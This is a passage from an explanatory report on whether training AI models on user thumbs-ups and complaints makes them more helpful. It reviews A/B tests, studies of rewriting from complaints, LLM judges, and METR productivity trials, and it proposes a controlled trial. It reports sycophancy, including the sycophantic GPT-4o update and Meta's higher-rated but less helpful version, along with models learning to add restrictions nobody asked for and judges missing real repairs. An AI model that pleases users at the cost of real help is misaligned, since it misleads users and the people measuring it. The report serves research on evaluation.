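A company could also exclude ratings from conversations in which users mainly seek reassurance. The experiments with the Qwen model support this, since its sycophancy rose with the share of such users and did not rise when there were none. Ratings on the length or layout of an answer would still count, because users can judge those for themselves. However, the conversations to exclude are hard to recognize. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a user's first message was a poor guide to whether they wanted approval. A company could exclude all ratings on relationships, health and similar subjects, but it would also lose honest complaints about bad advice and have to pay counsellors or doctors to judge the answers.

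## Testing whether the trained model helps users more

A company that gives approval a small weight, or leaves some ratings out of training, still has to find out whether the new model helps people more than the old one did. Most published tests measure something easier to measure than that. For the photo program, the company would have to check whether people end up with correctly dated photos.

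### What each kind of test can show

The tests in this table run from the weakest evidence of help to the strongest:

| Test | How it would apply to the photo program | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The model answers fixed questions about image files, and a computer checks the answers | Whether the model uses this knowledge when someone asks for a program |
| LLM judge | Another model reads two programs and picks the better one | A fault that shows up only on the user's files |
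| A/B test on the trained signal | The company trains on thumbs-ups, then compares thumbs-ups for the old and new versions | Wrong dates that users haven't noticed |
| A/B test on a different outcome | The company trains on thumbs-ups, then compares how many users come back to rename the same photos | Users who gave up or switched to another program |
| Randomized trial of task success | People receive one version at random, and someone checks the dates on their photos | People and tasks outside the trial |

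The order assumes that the company runs each test well. A test isn't always better because it uses real users. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good, while its expert testers had doubts about the update.

Benchmarks remain useful because they are standardized and cheap to repeat. But METR (2026), in a report on a survey of technical workers, notes that benchmarks may overstate what a model can do in real use and tend to cover tasks that are cheap to score. Randomized trials can be realistic, but they are very expensive.

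An outcome other than the training signal is only useful if it is hard to raise without helping users. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier field experiments that counted lines of code, commits or pull requests and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise all three without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. In the paper's own trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer to finish.

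### Why a rise in the trained signal is weak evidence

A result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Suppose a company trains a model on thumbs-ups. If the training makes the model more helpful, there is a 95% chance that thumbs-ups will rise. If it only makes the model more pleasing, there is still a 90% chance. Someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of real help at

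$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

so the A/B test has told them almost nothing. Now suppose the company checks the dates on users' photos instead, and this measure has an 80% chance of improving if the model is more helpful and a 5% chance if it is only more pleasing. An improvement would then raise the chance of real help from 50% to 94%.

The trained signal can even rise while help declines. Let an answer's signal be the sum of its help $h$ and its charm $c$, which stands for everything else that users reward. If both follow a normal distribution, selecting answers with a high signal changes their average help, for each point of signal gained, by

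$$\frac{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_{hc}}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\sigma_{hc}}$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_c$ measure how much help and charm vary between answers, and $\sigma_{hc}$ is their covariance, which is negative if charming answers tend to be less helpful. Suppose charm varies twice as much as help ($\sigma_h = 1$, $\sigma_c = 2$). If the two are unrelated, each extra point of signal brings 0.2 points of help. If their correlation is −0.6, the covariance is −1.2, and each extra point of signal costs about 0.08 points of help. An A/B test that measured only the signal would show the same gain in both cases.

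Meta's 28% increase in hearts fits this pattern, since the version that received more hearts scored lower on helpfulness. Cursor's drop in complaints is harder to interpret because the company published no separate measure of whether programmers got more done.

This kind of test is more informative when the trained signal fails to rise, because that suggests the training didn't improve even what it targeted. A company can therefore use the test to reject a model, but not to show that a model helps users.

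### Liu and colleagues: do the words of a complaint help?

The main dispute about training on user feedback is over what users' complaints add once a better model is available to write the answers. Liu and colleagues tested this in two steps.

They first had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each of 1,000 requests from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat that had led to complaints. For one answer, it saw only the request. For the other, it also saw the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two:

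| What the reward model saw | Rewrite preferred, LMSYS | Rewrite preferred, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the complaint | 48% | 44% |
| The request only | 19% | 9% |

The rewrites lost to the fresh answers slightly more often than they beat them, even when the reward model knew what the user had complained about. A weakness of this comparison is that GPT-4o-mini saw both the complaint and an old answer from a weaker model when rewriting, and the old answer may have made the rewrites worse.

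The second step was training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, on 20,000 conversations for each kind of data. GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions with a follow-up, all written by people. From WildBench, whose requests are on average more than five times as long, they used a random 500 requests. These are the results for training on WildChat:

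| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers labelled good or bad (KTO) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten from the complaints | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

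The rewrites gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench they did worse than both kinds of new answer. With LMSYS data, they again did worse on WildBench than new answers to random requests, by 4.4 points for Vicuna and 7.6 for Mistral. The MT-Bench results with this data were mixed.

Vicuna's results are a better guide than Mistral's to what would happen to a working chatbot, even though Mistral's drop, from 56.2 to 31.8, is larger. Mistral started at −19, so it could barely answer such requests, and most of what it learned was how to answer at all. Vicuna could already answer them, and training on the rewrites left it 5.4 points below the version trained on random requests and 2.6 points below where it had started.

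Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't help much either. Training on new answers to these requests worked better than training on new answers to random ones in two of four comparisons on MT-Bench and none of four on WildBench, though only one of the WildBench differences was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that complaints show a developer where a model most needs training.

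Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's long requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. This fits how they trained the models. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. The rewritten recipe is vegan, but the training example pairs it with the original request, which didn't mention vegan food. The model therefore learns to add restrictions that nobody asked for. The mismatch between request and rewrite also explains why the rewrites did so badly when the reward model was given only the request, as the trained model is.

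Errors in the labels may have made this worse. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints, but only 30% of its negative labels were correct in one of the researchers' own tests. If that held for the training data, most of the "complaints" were something else, such as new requests, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the earlier answers to fit them. Jin and colleagues lost most of their gain when they stopped filtering their rewrites, which shows how much such cases matter. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training on unfiltered rewrites, but much weaker evidence against using complaints at all.

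### Don-Yehiya and colleagues: do judges miss the repairs?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose five classes of feedback are widely used, replied to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They argue that feedback does lead to better answers, but that LLM judges don't detect the improvement.

They used Gemini 3 Flash, a large Google model, to filter complaints from open collections of real conversations. It removed those that reflected one person's wishes, such as the one about vegan pasta, and kept the 48% that it classified as applying to anyone with the same request. For 1,000 of the remaining complaints, Gemini 3 Flash and a small model, Qwen3-8B, each revised the original answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Both revisions started from the same answer, so this comparison isolates the effect of the complaint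 better than the one by Liu and colleagues.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the revisions in two ways. It first read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it, a measure called issue resolution. It then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
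| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |

Both revisions may have fixed the fault, so preferring the revision made without the complaint isn't always a mistake. The researchers therefore looked at the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue. The judge chose that revision in just 34% of the 215 cases for the large model and 54% of the 274 cases for the small one.

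Another version of the experiment used questions with known right answers. A model inserted one error into each of OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, in four different ways. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Simulated feedback that explained the error raised the share of successful repairs from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised the share by three and ten percentage points, respectively. In the decisive cases, the judge picked the repaired answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

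This is strong evidence that an LLM judge can miss a real repair. The researchers suggest that models struggle to judge what they can't fix themselves. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without help, but in 72% of cases where it needed feedback. Being distracted by style seems to be at least as important a cause. When the judge compared o3's original answer with the damaged copy, which was otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when it compared revisions that also differed in other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained more style changes.

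The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Issue resolution measures whether an answer did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to the complaint, so a higher score for that revision mainly shows that models can follow instructions. In the artificial data, the feedback was correct by design, but a real user may be mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that ethanol boils at 87 °C, an answer that gives in counts as resolving the issue, even though a judge would be right to prefer the other answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is only an approximation for real complaints.

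People also agreed poorly with the judge about whether an issue had been resolved in real conversations. Kappa was 0.24 on 63 revisions from those conversations, compared with 0.81 on the artificial data. If the annotator and the judge each counted 90% of the 63 revisions as resolved, that kappa would mean they agreed on 86% of them. If each counted 60%, which is close to the average of the four rates in the table, they would have agreed on only about 64%.

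Such errors affect the decisive cases most. Suppose that of 1,000 large-model cases, both revisions truly fixed the fault in 750, only the revision made with the complaint fixed it in 250, and one label in ten is wrong. The labels would then show resolution rates of 90% and 70%, almost exactly the published figures. About 203 of the 250 truly decisive cases would be labelled decisive, along with 68 others, which would make up a quarter of the cases with that label. Even if the judge had rejected the revision made with the complaint in all of those 68 cases, it would have chosen that revision in only about 45% of the 203 truly decisive ones. Random errors at this rate therefore don't explain the result. A systematic error might explain it, for instance if the judge counted any visible attempt to meet the complaint as a success.

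A human comparison could show whether the trained model helps users more, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it too difficult. The answers were long, the subjects varied, and the annotators couldn't be sure that a revision hadn't introduced new errors.

The larger gap is that they trained no model. They expect their findings to hold for training as well, but repairing an answer after seeing a complaint is a different task from answering the next person, who hasn't complained yet. Judges' failure to recognize repairs also doesn't fully explain the earlier training results. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks with the same instructions, but the models trained on rewrites did well on MT-Bench and badly on WildBench. A general bias against repaired answers should have lowered both scores. Showing the complaint to Liu and colleagues' reward model didn't help much either. It still preferred the fresh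 answer slightly more often, although it was an older and much smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two papers' findings could both be true, although their titles seem to conflict. One shows that training a model on answers rewritten in response to noisy, often personal complaints can make it worse at following clear requests. The other shows that complaints that would apply to any user help a model fix the answers they are about. Neither establishes whether training on well-filtered complaints helps later users.

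If judges miss repairs, their favourable results are less reliable too. The self-distillation gains that Kleine Buening and colleagues reported on AlpacaEval were scored by an LLM judge, as were most of the gains from DRIFT and WildFeedback. These methods may have helped users more than the scores suggest, or they may have mainly improved style.

### Do users know when a model has helped them?

If judges are unreliable, the obvious alternative is to ask the users. METR's trials of software developers show why their opinion isn't enough.

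In early 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude models. They recorded the time they spent on each task, including changes after review, and the study used these times as its measure. Because the tasks were fixed beforehand, nobody could improve the result by writing more code or splitting up the work.

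| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80. Experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting a 39% time saving and those in machine learning predicting 38%.

The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. It also tested AI from early 2025 on large, mature projects that the programmers knew extremely well, so it provides little evidence about today's models. The important result for user feedback is the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured, which appeared among experts who had just spent many hours with the tool. Many of them also kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort.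 Less effort is a real benefit, but a company that tracked return visits or satisfaction would have recorded a success and missed the lost time.

Programmers in this trial estimated AI's overall effect on their speed, which required them to imagine doing the same task without it. A user can report that a program crashed without making that comparison. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about asking users how much a model helped, but it casts less doubt on specific complaints.

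In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new participants (15% less to 9% more). But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR believes the true time saving was probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

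In the survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that such answers may be too high. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold value or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

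Comparing two models avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result didn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a computer can measure how fast a script runs. Participants also couldn't choose tasks that suited the AI, since the task was fixed. The pilot covered only one task and two models that differ in many ways, so it can't show what any one kind of training contributed. But a company could use the same design to compare two versions of a model that differ only in their training data.

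### A trial that could settle the question

A sound trial would start with one model and make six versions of it. All six would get the same standard post-training, so that no version gained simply by learning to answer requests, as Mistral did. Five would also get 50 million tokens of one kind of data:

| Version | Extra training data |
|---|---|
| Standard | None |
| Web text | New pages on the subjects that users ask about |
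| Annotator data | Paid annotators' comparisons of the model's answers to users' requests |
| Stronger model | A better model's answers to the same requests |
| Requests without reactions | The same conversations and training method as for user feedback, with the users' reactions removed |
| User feedback | The requests, the model's answers and the users' reactions |

The version without reactions is essential for checking whether a gain from training on user feedback comes from the reactions, rather than from the requests or the extra training. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, 50 million tokens is 50,000 conversations. These should be on-policy, meaning they come from people using the starting model, and none of these people should take part in the test.

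The trial should report results per dollar as well as per token, because the same number of tokens can cost more from one source than from another. If an annotator's comparison costs \$10, 50,000 of them cost \$500,000, while users' reactions cost little to collect. A company might sensibly choose user feedback even if it worked slightly less well per token.

Each participant would use one version for several weeks without knowing which. All versions should respond equally fast, since speed alone could make users more patient. Participants would bring their own tasks and, before seeing any answer, write down what a good result must do. For the photo program, they might write that every file name must match the date stored by the camera and that no photo may be lost. This step avoids the weakness of issue resolution, because participants set the standard of success before they have anything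 to complain about. Some tasks should be the same for everyone, as in METR's pilot, so that participants' choice of tasks can't affect the result.

The main outcome would be the share of tasks that succeed. Automatic tests would check tasks where possible, and experts who don't know which version the person used would judge the rest. People who stop using their version should stay in the analysis, with their unfinished tasks counted as failures. Otherwise a version's score could rise simply because the people it served badly stopped using it.

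The researchers should also record how long each task took and how helpful participants found the model, so they can see whether approval and success rise together. A month later, they should check whether the results have held up. Separate tests for false statements and sycophancy would catch harm that participants missed. For personal advice, where success is harder to define, experts would have to judge whether the answer was fair to everyone involved, and the result would be less certain.

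The number of participants depends on how small a difference the trial should detect. Suppose the standard version succeeds in 60% of tasks, each person does ten tasks, and results from the same person are slightly alike ($\rho = 0.1$). This similarity raises the number of tasks needed by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$. The user-feedback version has to be compared with five others, so each comparison should use a stricter significance level of 1% instead of 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, the trial would need:

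| True difference in success | People per version | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 415 | 2,500 |
| 3 percentage points | about 1,170 | 7,000 |
| 1 percentage point | about 10,600 | 64,000 |

A three-point difference seems a reasonable target, given how small most of the published gains from user feedback are. Detecting it would take 70,000 tasks. If each took half an hour and participants earned \$50 an hour, as in METR's second trial, the tasks would cost \$1.75 million, not counting any experts' fees. A company with its own product could run the test for much less, because its users already have tasks to do.

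Measuring time precisely also takes a large trial. The confidence interval in METR's first trial was about 18 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to three points on either side would take roughly 38 times as many tasks, or more than 9,000.

More participants can't make up for having only one training run of each version, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Liu and colleagues repeated each of their fine-tuning runs five times for this reason. If success rates typically vary by one percentage point between runs, comparing one run of each version has a typical error of 1.4 points, however many people take part. With five runs of each version, spread across the participants, the error falls to about 0.6 points.

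### Which parts researchers have done

Researchers have carried out most of the pieces of this trial separately:

| Part of the trial | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback against the same method without it | Jin and colleagues' controls for rewriting and for users' histories | Real users' success, since LLM judges scored these comparisons |
| User feedback against a stronger model's answers | Liu and colleagues, with 20,000 conversations for each | Reliable labels and people to judge the results |
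| User feedback against annotator data | Peng and colleagues' comparison of reward models | Equal amounts of data and a test with users |
| User feedback against web text | None of the studies described here | The whole comparison |
| Random assignment of live users | Meta's test of hearts and Cursor's test of Composer | An outcome well separated from the training signal |
| Random assignment to models, with measured results | Mozannar and colleagues' coding study and METR's pilot | Models that differ only in their training data |
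| Task success after training on people's reactions | Chen and colleagues' game with abstract shapes | Everyday tasks and rival kinds of data |

The missing comparison with web text is the least urgent, because adding 50 million tokens to a corpus of several trillion would probably change little. The most important comparison is between user feedback and the same conversations without the reactions, and a company could run only that one. With two versions and the usual 5% significance level, detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,570 people doing ten tasks each.
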